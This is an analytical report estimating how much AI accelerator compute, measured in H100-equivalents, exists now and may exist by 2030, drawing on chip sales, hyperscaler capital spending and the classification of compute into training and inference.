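# Projecting total AI compute to 2030 and the share that goes to inference

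## What counts as AI compute, and what separates training from inference?

AI compute is the computing capacity used to develop and run artificial intelligence models. Nearly all of it comes from AI accelerators, or AI chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Its two broad uses are training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference runs the trained model to do tasks such as answering questions or writing programs. A forecast to 2030 requires estimates of how much capacity will exist and how much of it will go to inference. Analysts use several units and definitions for both, and the choice can change an answer by a factor of two.

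### The chip and the unit

A language model works mainly by multiplying large tables of numbers. Each multiplication consists of many independent small sums, so a chip with thousands of arithmetic units can do them in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips all work this way. Their speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s) and depends on how many bits they use for each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI.

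Analysts usually count capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, defines the unit by peak 8-bit speed:

H100e = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

Nvidia advertises speeds for sparse tables, in which a fixed share of the entries are zero and the hardware skips them, and this doubles the figure. Its H100 datasheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity and half that, 1,979 trillion, for dense tables.

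Take the GB200, a newer chip that Nvidia sells mostly in racks of 72 GPUs. Nvidia's specification gives the rack 720,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, again with sparsity. The conversion takes three steps:

- 720,000 ÷ 72 = 10,000 trillion per GPU, with sparsity
- 10,000 ÷ 2 = 5,000 trillion per GPU, dense
- 5,000 ÷ 1,979 = 2.53 H100e per GPU

A full rack comes to 182 H100e. An analyst who forgets to halve, or who mistakes Nvidia's "superchip" (a module with two GPUs) for a single chip, gets 5.05 H100e per GPU.

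Sources define the H100-equivalent (H100e) differently. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) uses 16-bit speed. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, multiplies speed by the number of bits. The choice makes no difference for Nvidia's main chips, and the GB200 comes out at 2.53 H100e on all three definitions, but it can matter for other chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data rates the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese company Cambricon, at 0.26 H100e, based on a reported 8-bit speed of 512 trillion operations per second. Other reports put its 16-bit speed at 345 trillion, which would make it 0.35 H100e.

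### What the unit leaves out

A chip's output depends on how fast it reads memory as well as on its peak arithmetic speed. To generate a token, the word fragment a language model handles as one unit, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second but read only 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it can do about 590 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A parameter stored in 8 bits takes up one byte and needs roughly two operations per token. By this simplified calculation, a chip that serves one request at a time spends nearly all its time waiting for memory, and it must handle about 300 requests together before arithmetic becomes the limit.

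Networking matters too, because a large model has to be spread over many chips that exchange results as they work. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, an Epoch AI report (Li, 2026), adds memory and communication between chips to the comparison. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports Li's result that Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the H100's capacity for agentic work (long tasks done in many steps) but only 2.5 times its 8-bit speed. For the newest racks, this gap casts doubt on Dean's claim that processing performance is a strong proxy for inference as well as training.

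The GB300 and GB200 both count as 2.53 H100e because they have the same 8-bit speed. But SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second for the GB300, compared with 10,000 trillion for the GB200.

### The same fleet in gigawatts and dollars

Forecasters often start from electric power or spending, because companies disclose these more readily than chip counts. Neither converts to H100e at a fixed rate. The table combines the power figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) with the chip prices in Epoch AI's sales methodology. Power means IT power, which is the power drawn by servers and other computing equipment. The price excludes most of the cost of servers, networks and buildings.

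| | One million H100s | One million GB200s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.00 million H100e | 2.53 million H100e | 2.5 |
| IT power | 1.45 GW | 2.09 GW | 1.4 |
| Chip cost | about $25 billion | $33–42 billion | 1.3–1.7 |

As newer chips arrive, a fleet grows faster measured in H100e than in gigawatts or dollars, so converting between these units requires knowing or guessing the mix of chips.

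Power figures in gigawatts are also ambiguous. One million H100s draw 0.7 GW for the chips alone at their rated maximum, 1.45 GW with the rest of the computing equipment (IT power), and between 1.6 and 2.5 GW with cooling and other losses in the building. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 but did not make clear which measure it meant. Epoch AI thinks IT power is by far the most likely meaning and estimates 1.74 million H100e on that basis. If the figure covered whole facilities, the estimate would be just over one million.

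### Sold, running and busy

The installed base is all the capacity in existence at a given date, less what owners have retired. Additions are the capacity newly sold or installed over a period. Some published growth rates describe the installed base, and others describe additions. Emberson estimated that total available capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022 (*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024 (*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). These figures are compatible because they cover different quantities and different years.

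A growth rate for annual additions is easily misapplied to the total stock, which can grow at a different rate. Epoch AI estimates that the chip designers it covers sold over 10 million H100e in 2025, bringing the total to about 20 million. If additions grew 2.5 times the next year and no chips were retired, they would add about 25 million H100e and raise the stock to 45 million, 2.25 times its previous size. The stock's annual growth would approach 2.5 times only after several such years. Epoch AI makes no allowance for retirements in its sales data because it considers most of the stock too new for them to matter much.

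Chips that a company has bought may still be in a warehouse or half installed. Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters between sale and use, but admits that detailed evidence is lacking. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months and later cut this to weeks. Overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months in early 2025. Even a short lag matters when the stock of chips is growing fast. If it grows 3.3 times a year, it was only 74% of its present size three months ago, so a three-month lag means that about a quarter of all chips are not yet running. Epoch AI's estimate for Google at the end of 2025 is close to this, with 3.4 million of its 5.0 million H100e operational.

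Chips are sometimes idle, and they seldom reach peak speed when working. Utilisation can mean either the share of hours in which a chip has work or the share of its peak arithmetic speed that it achieves. A chip that spends all day waiting on memory has high utilisation by the first measure and low utilisation by the second. Dean assumes 40% of peak, while Epoch AI does not model utilisation in its estimates of what developers use. If 70% of chips were running at 40% of peak, 100 H100-equivalents sold would do as much arithmetic as 28 H100s at full speed.

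Owning chips is also easily confused with using them. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns the chips, but most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, rent theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use.

### Training, R&D, serving and internal inference

Training is computation that changes a model's parameters, while inference uses the model with its parameters fixed. In training, the developer runs data through the model, measures the error, and works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and inference about two.

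The final training run of a released model uses only part of the compute needed to develop it. R&D compute consists of final training runs, experiments, failed runs and the production of synthetic data. Inference is called serving when the output goes to customers, paying or not, and internal inference when it goes to the developer's own staff and agents.

These definitions apply beyond chatbots. Meta uses AI chips to choose posts and advertisements, and some analysts guessed in mid-2025 that such systems used 50–60% of its GPUs. Training these systems is R&D and running them for users is serving, but a count limited to frontier models would omit both.

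Most computation falls clearly on one side or the other. Some does not, and the amounts involved are large.

In reinforcement learning, the type of computation can differ from its purpose. A model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Writing the attempts is inference by type but training by purpose, since the text is used only to change the model. Even when compute is sorted by type, the inference share depends on whether it is measured in operations or chip-hours. If the developer trains once on every token the model writes, writing accounts for two of every eight operations, or 25%. If the chips also reach 40% of peak speed when training but only 10% when writing, figures chosen for illustration, writing takes 57% of the chip-hours in the same run.

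Developers create synthetic data by using a finished model to generate text that they will train a later model on. This is inference because the finished model's parameters don't change, but its purpose is R&D. The model may be the same one that customers use. Developers may also train on past customer conversations. The compute used for those conversations still counts as serving customers, because it would have been used anyway.

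The hardest case to classify is a coding agent, a model that writes and tests software over many steps, when the AI developer's own researchers use it. When an outside programmer uses the same agent, the computation is the same and is plainly serving. The researchers also want the code itself rather than text to train on, so the immediate purpose is inference, but the ultimate purpose is a better model. Internal inference is therefore a separate category, so that readers who classify compute by its ultimate purpose can move it to R&D. Any experiments the agent launches are R&D in either case.

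Dean's projection for a leading AI company in late 2027 shows how much depends on how compute is classified. It comes from a scenario in which AI automates much of AI research, so it serves here as an example rather than a forecast. The shares are rounded, and the agents' share is set at 5%, the low end of Dean's 5–10% range, so that the column adds up to 100%.

| Use of compute | Share | Sorted by purpose | Sorted by type |
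|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 20% | Serving | Inference |
| Running research agents | 5% | Internal inference | Inference |
| Writing synthetic data | 20% | R&D | Inference |
| Experiments | 35% | R&D | Mixed |
| Training runs | 20% | R&D | Mixed |

Inference takes 25% of the company's compute when classified by purpose, or 20% without the research agents. When compute is classified by type, inference takes at least 45%. That share would rise to about 73% if the chips generated text for half the time they spend on experiments and training runs. The half is a guess, but reinforcement learning makes it plausible.

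For a forecast of how compute will be divided, sorting it by purpose is better than sorting it by type of computation. Serving brings in revenue and grows with customers' demand, whereas R&D is an investment that a developer can expand or cut. Financial accounts follow the same division, and developers publish almost nothing about types of computation. Sorting by type is useful for other questions. For example, a chip designer deciding whether to add memory or arithmetic capacity should consider how much text the chips generate, whatever the text is for. From here on, "inference share" means the share of capacity that goes to serving and internal inference, with internal inference shown separately where the evidence allows.

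A company's reported R&D spending may well include the agents its researchers use, in which case its published inference share covers only serving. Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centres. This is serving in any count of the world's compute, but analysts disagree on whether to attribute it to the developer. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute spending went to R&D, and that Microsoft's serving of OpenAI models may have used up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. Adding that upper figure to OpenAI's total would raise its inference share from about 50% to 60%.

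## How much AI compute is installed now?

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips by the end of 2025, and the total had probably reached about 40 million by September 2026. Most designers do not disclose how many chips they sell, so both figures are based on Epoch AI's estimates, which start mainly from company accounts.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia sells more AI chips than any other company and reports its revenue from them every quarter. Epoch AI starts with the revenue that Nvidia labels "compute", which leaves out most networking equipment, and deducts a few percent for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models, relying mostly on what Nvidia's executives say when they present results. It then divides each model's revenue by its average price to get the number of chips, and converts that number to H100e.

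In the quarter that ended in April 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, a chip it had slowed down to comply with US export rules for China. That was about 13% of its compute revenue, so total compute revenue was about $35 billion. Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200, brought in nearly 70%, and the H100 and its successor, the H200, made up the rest. The table uses the midpoints of Epoch AI's price ranges, treats all Blackwell chips as GB200s and omits the small deduction for software.

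| Chip | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips | H100e per chip | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | $24.5 billion | $37,200 | 659,000 | 2.53 | 1.67 million H100e |
| H100 and H200 | $5.9 billion | $25,600 | 230,000 | 1 | 0.23 million H100e |
| H20 | $4.6 billion | $11,400 | 404,000 | 0.15 | 0.06 million H100e |
| Total | $35.0 billion | | 1.29 million | | 1.96 million H100e |

The H20 accounts for nearly a third of the chips but only 3% of the compute, so a count of chips would be a poor measure of capacity.

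Prices are the least reliable input. Epoch AI's price range for the GB200 is $33,000 to $42,000, partly because Nvidia sells some chips alone and others inside complete servers. The quarter's total would be 2.2 million H100e if every price in the table were at the low end of its range, and 1.7 million if every price were at the high end. The revenue split between models matters less, since moving five percentage points from the GB200 to the H100 lowers the total by under 3%.

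Epoch AI accounts for these uncertainties by running the calculation many times, each time drawing every uncertain input at random from its range. It uses the median result as its estimate and the middle 90% of results as its interval. For example, it estimates that Nvidia sold 215,200 A100s, the H100's predecessor, in the third quarter of 2022, with an interval from 165,500 to 279,500. Across all chip designers, most intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the estimate.

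Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million H100s and H200s and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The close match for the H100 and H200 is weaker evidence for the model because Epoch AI had already adjusted it in response to Nvidia's figure. According to its changelog, Epoch AI fixed an error in its code, found that the corrected model gave more of these chips than Nvidia had disclosed, and raised its price assumptions slightly. The Blackwell estimate is about 15% below Huang's figure. At 2.53 H100e per chip, making up the difference would add about 1.2 million H100e.

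### Google, Amazon and the smaller designers

Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that arranges their manufacture. The price is not public, so Epoch AI estimates what Google spends and what each chip costs.

Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2025 financial year. Around 65% of that came from custom AI chips, and Google accounted for perhaps 90% of the custom chips, which puts its spending at about $12 billion. For the price, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, and then applies Broadcom's profit margin:

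price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

A TPUv7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $12,500 at a 60% margin. Epoch AI's median estimate is $12,000, although one research firm estimated $8,000.

The mix of chip models affects estimates of compute much more for Google than for Nvidia. At Epoch AI's median prices, $12 billion would buy 1.0 million TPUv7s or 2.9 million of the smaller v6e. In January 2026, after talking to experts, Epoch AI revised its estimates to assume a faster move by Google to newer chips. That change and a lower margin raised its estimate of total TPU compute by 36%, but its estimate of the number of chips by only 5%.

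Estimates of installed chips can be far too high, as happened with Amazon's Trainium2. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) started from two Amazon campuses built for Anthropic, where satellite images and company statements suggested there were 1.3 million chips. They guessed that these were about half of all Trainium2s, which gave a total of 2.5 million. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI cut its estimate to match. Since one H100e is about 1.5 Trainium2s, this removed roughly 0.7 million H100e from the estimated world total. The error came mainly from guessing how many chips were elsewhere, since the evidence from the campuses was fairly good.

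Combining other analysts' counts, You and colleagues estimate 530,000 H100e for Huawei in 2025. Those counts vary widely. SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 chips for that year, while the US Commerce Department gave 200,000. AMD reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors together, so the revenue has to be split before the Nvidia method can work. Both companies account for so little compute that even large errors in their estimates would hardly change the world total.

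### The total so far

Epoch AI's sales database showed a total of over 15 million H100e when it was released on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* adds that these chips would draw over 10 GW, before counting servers, cooling and other overheads. By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) was using a total of about 20 million for the end of 2025. Most of the increase probably reflects one more quarter of sales, since the same analysis puts the total at about 16 million at the end of September 2025.

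Designers sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, raising the total from 16 to 20 million. If quarterly sales then grew at the 2.5-times annual rate that Juniewicz and You found, or about 26% a quarter, the next three quarters added 5.0, 6.3 and 7.9 million. The total at the end of September 2026 would then be roughly 39 million.

Another figure supports this. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a summary of its research, reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that describes the total stock in the year to September 2026, the stock grew from 16 million to 42 million. The main weakness of the lower figure is that its starting point, 4 million, is the difference between two rounded numbers. Starting from 3.5 or 4.5 million instead gives a range of 37 to 42 million. Sales may also have dipped while customers waited for Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. Nvidia had started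 shipping Rubin chips but, as Epoch AI notes, had recognised no revenue from them by the end of July. If sales kept to the same path in the fourth quarter, the total would be about 49 million at the end of 2026.

Somala and You, in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their combined compute doubled to 2 million H100e because the average chip was also about 20% more powerful. That is roughly a quarter of the 7.9 million H100e estimated above for all designers.

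### Sold but not yet running

Epoch AI estimates how much of this total is running by using the sales total from one or two quarters earlier. The table applies the same method to the September 2026 estimate.

| Date | Sold | Running, one-quarter lag | Running, two-quarter lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | 20 million H100e | 16 million | 12 million |
| End of September 2026 | 39 million H100e | 31 million | 25 million |

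The lag between selling chips and running them could alone put installed AI compute at the end of 2025 anywhere from 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents (H100e), a range as wide as one quarter's sales. The gap between chips sold and chips running also widens as sales grow, even if installation gets no slower. With a one-quarter lag, this gap was 4 million H100e in December 2025 and 8 million nine months later.

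Chips can also be delayed before installation. Nvidia may record a sale when a server manufacturer buys its chips, which can be well before a cloud company receives the finished servers. Politics can also delay delivery. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The H200 has the same 8-bit speed as the H100, so they equal about 600,000 H100e. If Nvidia has booked the sales, these chips count towards the installed base even though they are not in use.

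### How much do retirements matter?

Epoch AI thinks an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. How far its totals overstate the installed base by including retired chips depends on growth. If the total ever sold has grown by a constant factor each year, and every chip retires at the same age, then:

retired share = 1 ÷ (annual growth factor)^(lifetime in years)

| Annual growth of the total | Retired, 3-year life | Retired, 6-year life |
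|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2.5 times | 6% | 0.4% |
| 2 times | 13% | 2% |
| 1.5 times | 30% | 9% |

At recent growth rates, retiring chips after three years would remove only about 3% of the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 0.6 million, so it is reasonable to leave out retirements for now. Leaving them out is much less safe in a forecast where growth slows. After several years of growth of 1.5 times a year, a three-year life would remove almost a third of all chips ever sold, and a six-year life would remove less than a tenth.

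Owners may also retire chips before they break. GB200s provide about 75% more compute than H100s for the same IT power, so a shortage of power could lead owners to replace H100s that still work. If chips are scarcer than power, those H100s are worth keeping.

### Checks against buildings, parts and customs records

Analysts can estimate how many chips a data centre could hold from satellite images of its construction and from permits, which often list the power equipment it will use. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its database covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The GPU cluster inventory behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025.

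The 44% is a share of an estimated world total, so it cannot confirm that total, but it does make a large overestimate unlikely. If the true total were half as large, the 86 sites would hold nearly 90% of the world's AI compute, leaving very little for all the smaller data centres that cloud companies, governments and universities run. The 44% is much weaker evidence against an underestimate, because unmapped buildings could hold any number of chips. The estimates for individual sites are also uncertain, with Epoch AI's 80% interval for one site generally extending a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

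The supply of memory and packaging limits how many chips designers can ship. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how Epoch calculates the parts needed to make the chips in its sales figures and compares this requirement with analysts' estimates of supply.

Analysts can use customs records to trace where advanced AI chips go, because nearly all of them pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. Epoch AI combines customs data with estimates of China's own production and finds that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the US share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, because it relies on weaker models such as the H20.

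Most of these checks come from Epoch AI itself, which makes them less independent. The disclosures from Nvidia and Amazon are better tests because the companies know the true numbers. Nvidia's showed that the Blackwell estimate was about 15% too low, and Amazon's showed that the first Trainium2 estimate was nearly 80% too high.

### Who owns the chips, and where they are

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five US hyperscalers owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The table combines the ownership shares it reports with Epoch AI's figure for Meta. The figures for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and for all other owners, are calculated by subtraction.

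| Owner | Compute, end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million H100e | about 25% |
| Meta | 2.3 million H100e | roughly 10% |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together | about 7 million H100e | about 35% |
| Chinese companies | about 1 million H100e | just over 5% |
| All others, including CoreWeave and xAI | under 5 million H100e | under 25% |

Google's lead comes from its TPUs, which make up almost 4 million of its 5 million H100e. At the median prices above, Google pays about $5,200 per H100e for a TPUv7, excluding its own design costs, compared with about $14,700 for a GB200. TPU shipments will become a less reliable measure of what Google owns because outside customers such as Anthropic began buying the chips in 2026.

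The share of AI compute that hyperscalers own (70%) and the share located in the United States according to customs records (72%) are close by coincidence. US companies own data centres abroad, and many chips in the United States belong to firms other than the hyperscalers.

China's share is less certain. It is just over 5% in the ownership estimate and about 10% in the customs data. The two use different methods and cover different periods, with the customs data running into 2026. Smuggling could explain much of the gap, because the ownership estimate excludes smuggled chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That would be 0.45 million H100e if all were H100s or 1.1 million if all were GB200s, between 2% and 6% of the world total at the end of 2025.

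Later evidence suggests a larger amount. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If that figure refers to IT power, it corresponds to about 1.0 million H100e if the chips were H100s, or 1.8 million if they were GB200s. Trade figures are consistent with this. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

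Smuggling hardly affects the world total, because Nvidia's revenue already includes smuggled chips, but it means some compute is counted in the wrong country. Neither China figure includes the chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

### Chips that the total leaves out

Epoch AI covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. Meta and Microsoft also make AI chips for their own use, but Epoch AI says they produce far fewer than Google and Amazon. The 2025 figures also omit Amazon's Trainium3, which became generally available that December. An early Morgan Stanley forecast put 2025 Trainium3 production at about 180,000 chips.

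The total also leaves out older and weaker hardware. The Nvidia figures start in 2022, Google's in 2023 and most others in 2024. The total excludes gaming GPUs, although some people run AI models on them. Epoch AI also assumes that Nvidia sold none of its lower-grade L40 data-centre chips. This causes little error in the total because the model counts L40 revenue as H100 revenue.

These omissions are probably a few percent of the 2025 total, less than the uncertainty about prices. They could grow as more companies design their own chips. Broadcom has started shipping OpenAI's first-generation chips, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

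## What do past growth and planned spending imply for 2030?

At any growth rate Epoch AI has published, cumulative sales would rise from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to more than one billion by the end of 2030. Projections based on spending are mostly lower, from about 300 million to 1.4 billion, because they account for the money each growth rate would require. Neither method includes limits on chip production or electricity supply.

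### Three published growth rates

| Annual growth | What grew | Period | 20 million H100e after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | Total stock of Nvidia chips | Since 2019 | 1.3 billion |
| 2.5 times | Quarterly sales, all major designers | Since 2024 | 2.0 billion |
| 3.3 times | Quarterly sales, all major designers | Since 2022 | 7.8 billion |

The lowest rate comes from Epoch AI's series for the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projects the same rate to the end of the decade. It measures recent growth, examines the causes, and assumes that growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop. The report names three things that could change the trend: a shift in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or power, and the automation of AI research, which could speed growth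 up.

The Nvidia series leaves out Google and Amazon, and half of it covers the years before ChatGPT, when far fewer companies wanted AI chips. It also largely predates Blackwell. Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, made up 77% of the total at the time.

Epoch AI describes the 3.3-fold rate as growth in total capacity, but Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* fitted it to quarterly sales. Both rates therefore measure growth in sales, and the 3.3-fold rate is higher than the 2.5-fold rate mainly because it includes 2023, when sales grew unusually fast. Epoch AI's data show that Nvidia sold about 77,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 and 450,000 in the last quarter of 2023, nearly six times as many. Using the 3.3-fold rate for a forecast means assuming that surges like this will keep happening.

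Small differences in the growth rate compound into large differences in total compute over five years. The 90% interval around the 3.3-fold rate runs from 2.7 to 4.1, which would put the 2030 total between 2.9 billion and 23 billion H100e.

The 2.5-fold rate, which Epoch AI published on 29 October 2026, is the best guide of the three because it covers all the major designers and excludes the 2023 surge. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI did not find statistically significant evidence of this. Growth in the total stock has also slowed a little. The stock tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports 2.6-fold growth for the most recent year.

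### Projecting sales instead of the stock

Projecting annual chip sales and adding them up is more informative than multiplying the stock of compute by a growth rate, because it shows how many chips designers would need to sell each year.

If the stock tripled in 2025, two-thirds of the 20 million H100e, or 13.3 million, were sold that year. The table projects sales from that figure along three paths. In the first, sales grow by a factor of 2.5 every year. In the second, the growth factor falls from 2.5 in 2026 to 2.2, 1.9, 1.6 and then 1.4 in 2030. In the third, sales grow by a factor of 2.5 in 2026 and then stay flat.

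| End of year | Steady growth of 2.5 times | Growth slows to 1.4 times | Sales flat after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million H100e | 20 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 53 million | 53 million | 53 million |
| 2027 | 136 million | 126 million | 87 million |
| 2028 | 344 million | 265 million | 120 million |
| 2029 | 864 million | 488 million | 153 million |
| 2030 | 2.2 billion | 800 million | 186 million |

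On the first path, sales in 2030 alone make up 60% of the final total, so the projection depends mostly on the year that is hardest to predict. It will also be hard to tell early which path the world is on, because the first two would still differ by only 8% at the end of 2027, less than the error in Epoch AI's sales estimates.

The starting point matters much less. Working backwards from fourth-quarter sales of 4 million H100e, at the same growth rate, gives 11.7 million for 2025 instead of 13.3 million. That would lower the first path's result from 2.2 billion to 1.9 billion.

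These totals include chips that owners will have retired. If chips lasted only three years, everything sold by the end of 2027 would be retired by the end of 2030. That would cut the total by 6% on the first path, 16% on the second and 46% on the third, leaving only about 100 million H100e on the third path.

### Spending times price-performance

The second method starts from money. Sales of computing capacity grow with the amount buyers spend and with price-performance, the capacity that each dollar buys:

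growth in additions = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Epoch AI found that hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, have raised their capital expenditure (capex) by about 70% a year. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these trends imply that the compute hyperscalers buy grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year (1.7 × 1.3), slightly below the factor of 2.5 that Epoch AI measured in sales.

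The 30% figure fits the prices of Nvidia's chips. A dollar buys 1.74 times as much capacity in a GB200 as in an H100. Nvidia first sold H100s in the third quarter of 2022 and Blackwell chips in the fourth quarter of 2024. The gain over that time works out to 28% a year.

Most of that gain, however, came when buyers switched to Blackwell, which helps explain why additions grew 2.7 times in 2025 while hyperscaler capex grew 70%. Price-performance would have had to improve by 59% that year to account for the whole difference. Purchases of Google's cheaper TPUs and a rise in the share of capex spent on chips may also explain some of the difference.

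Price-performance could also improve more slowly than 30% a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that high-bandwidth memory has risen from 52% of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63%. The investment bank Jefferies thinks shortages have given memory makers unprecedented power over prices, according to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). If price-performance improved by only 15% a year and spending grew by 70% a year, the compute added each year would be just under twice the amount added the year before.

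### What the hyperscalers spend

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to calculations from their results in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The table combines Fitzgerald's figures with two other sources. The 2024 figure is calculated from Fitzgerald's remark that that quarter's spending equalled 84% of the 2024 total.

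| Year | Companies | Capex |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Four | about $250 billion |
| 2025 | Four and Oracle | about $440 billion |
| 2026 | Four | $720–740 billion (company guidance) |
| 2027 | Four | $1.04 trillion (analysts' consensus) |

The 2025 figure follows from IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex &gt; $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025). The 2027 consensus comes from a Jefferies note of 5 November 2026, which the Chinese financial news site 金融界 summarised in *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026).

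From 2024 to 2026 the four companies' capex grew 2.9 times, or 71% a year. The consensus for 2027 is only 42% above the middle of the 2026 guidance. If price-performance improves by 30%, additions would grow 1.9 times in 2027, well below the recent 2.5 times.

Analysts' forecasts may be too low again, though. In December 2025, the consensus forecast for 2026 spending was just over $600 billion for five companies. Four of them, excluding Oracle, now expect to spend at least $720 billion. If 2027 spending exceeds the consensus by a similar 20%, it will again grow by about 70%.

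The 2027 figure is also only about a fifth above the quarterly rate that the four companies' guidance implies for the fourth quarter. They had spent $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves around $215 billion for that quarter. Spending $1.04 trillion in 2027 would average $260 billion a quarter. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase.

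The companies have already committed much of the money. Google reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations. 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026) puts the total for the four companies and Oracle at over $3 trillion. These contracts run for years and include energy and rent, so the totals are not capex forecasts. They do make a sudden collapse in spending less likely.

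Capex is an imperfect measure of spending on AI chips. Some of it pays for leases, power contracts and upkeep of existing systems, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). IEEE ComSoc estimated that about 75% of hyperscaler capex in 2026 would go to AI. Google says that servers and networking equipment make up about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure.

A rough calculation suggests the money is enough to buy the chips in the sales projection. Applying both percentages to $730 billion leaves $360 billion for AI servers and networks. If the hyperscalers' share of spending matches their 71% share of the world's AI compute, the world total is about $500 billion. Designers sell 33 million H100e in 2026 under the projection, so about $15,000 is available for each. A GB200 costs nearly that much per H100e before servers and networks are added, but a TPUv7 costs only about a third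 as much, so a mix of the two would fit within the budget.

The hyperscalers' share of compute was lower in early 2024, at 63%, according to Epoch AI. Their growth therefore overstated growth in the world total by about 7% a year. It could instead understate that growth if specially created companies, whose spending doesn't appear in hyperscalers' accounts, buy more of the chips.

### When capex overtakes cash flow

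Until recently, hyperscalers could pay for their data centres from operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. Epoch AI fitted trends to five hyperscalers' accounts from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, and found that capex grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. On those trends, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash-flow trend at different dates puts the crossing between the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for seasonality delays it by about one quarter.

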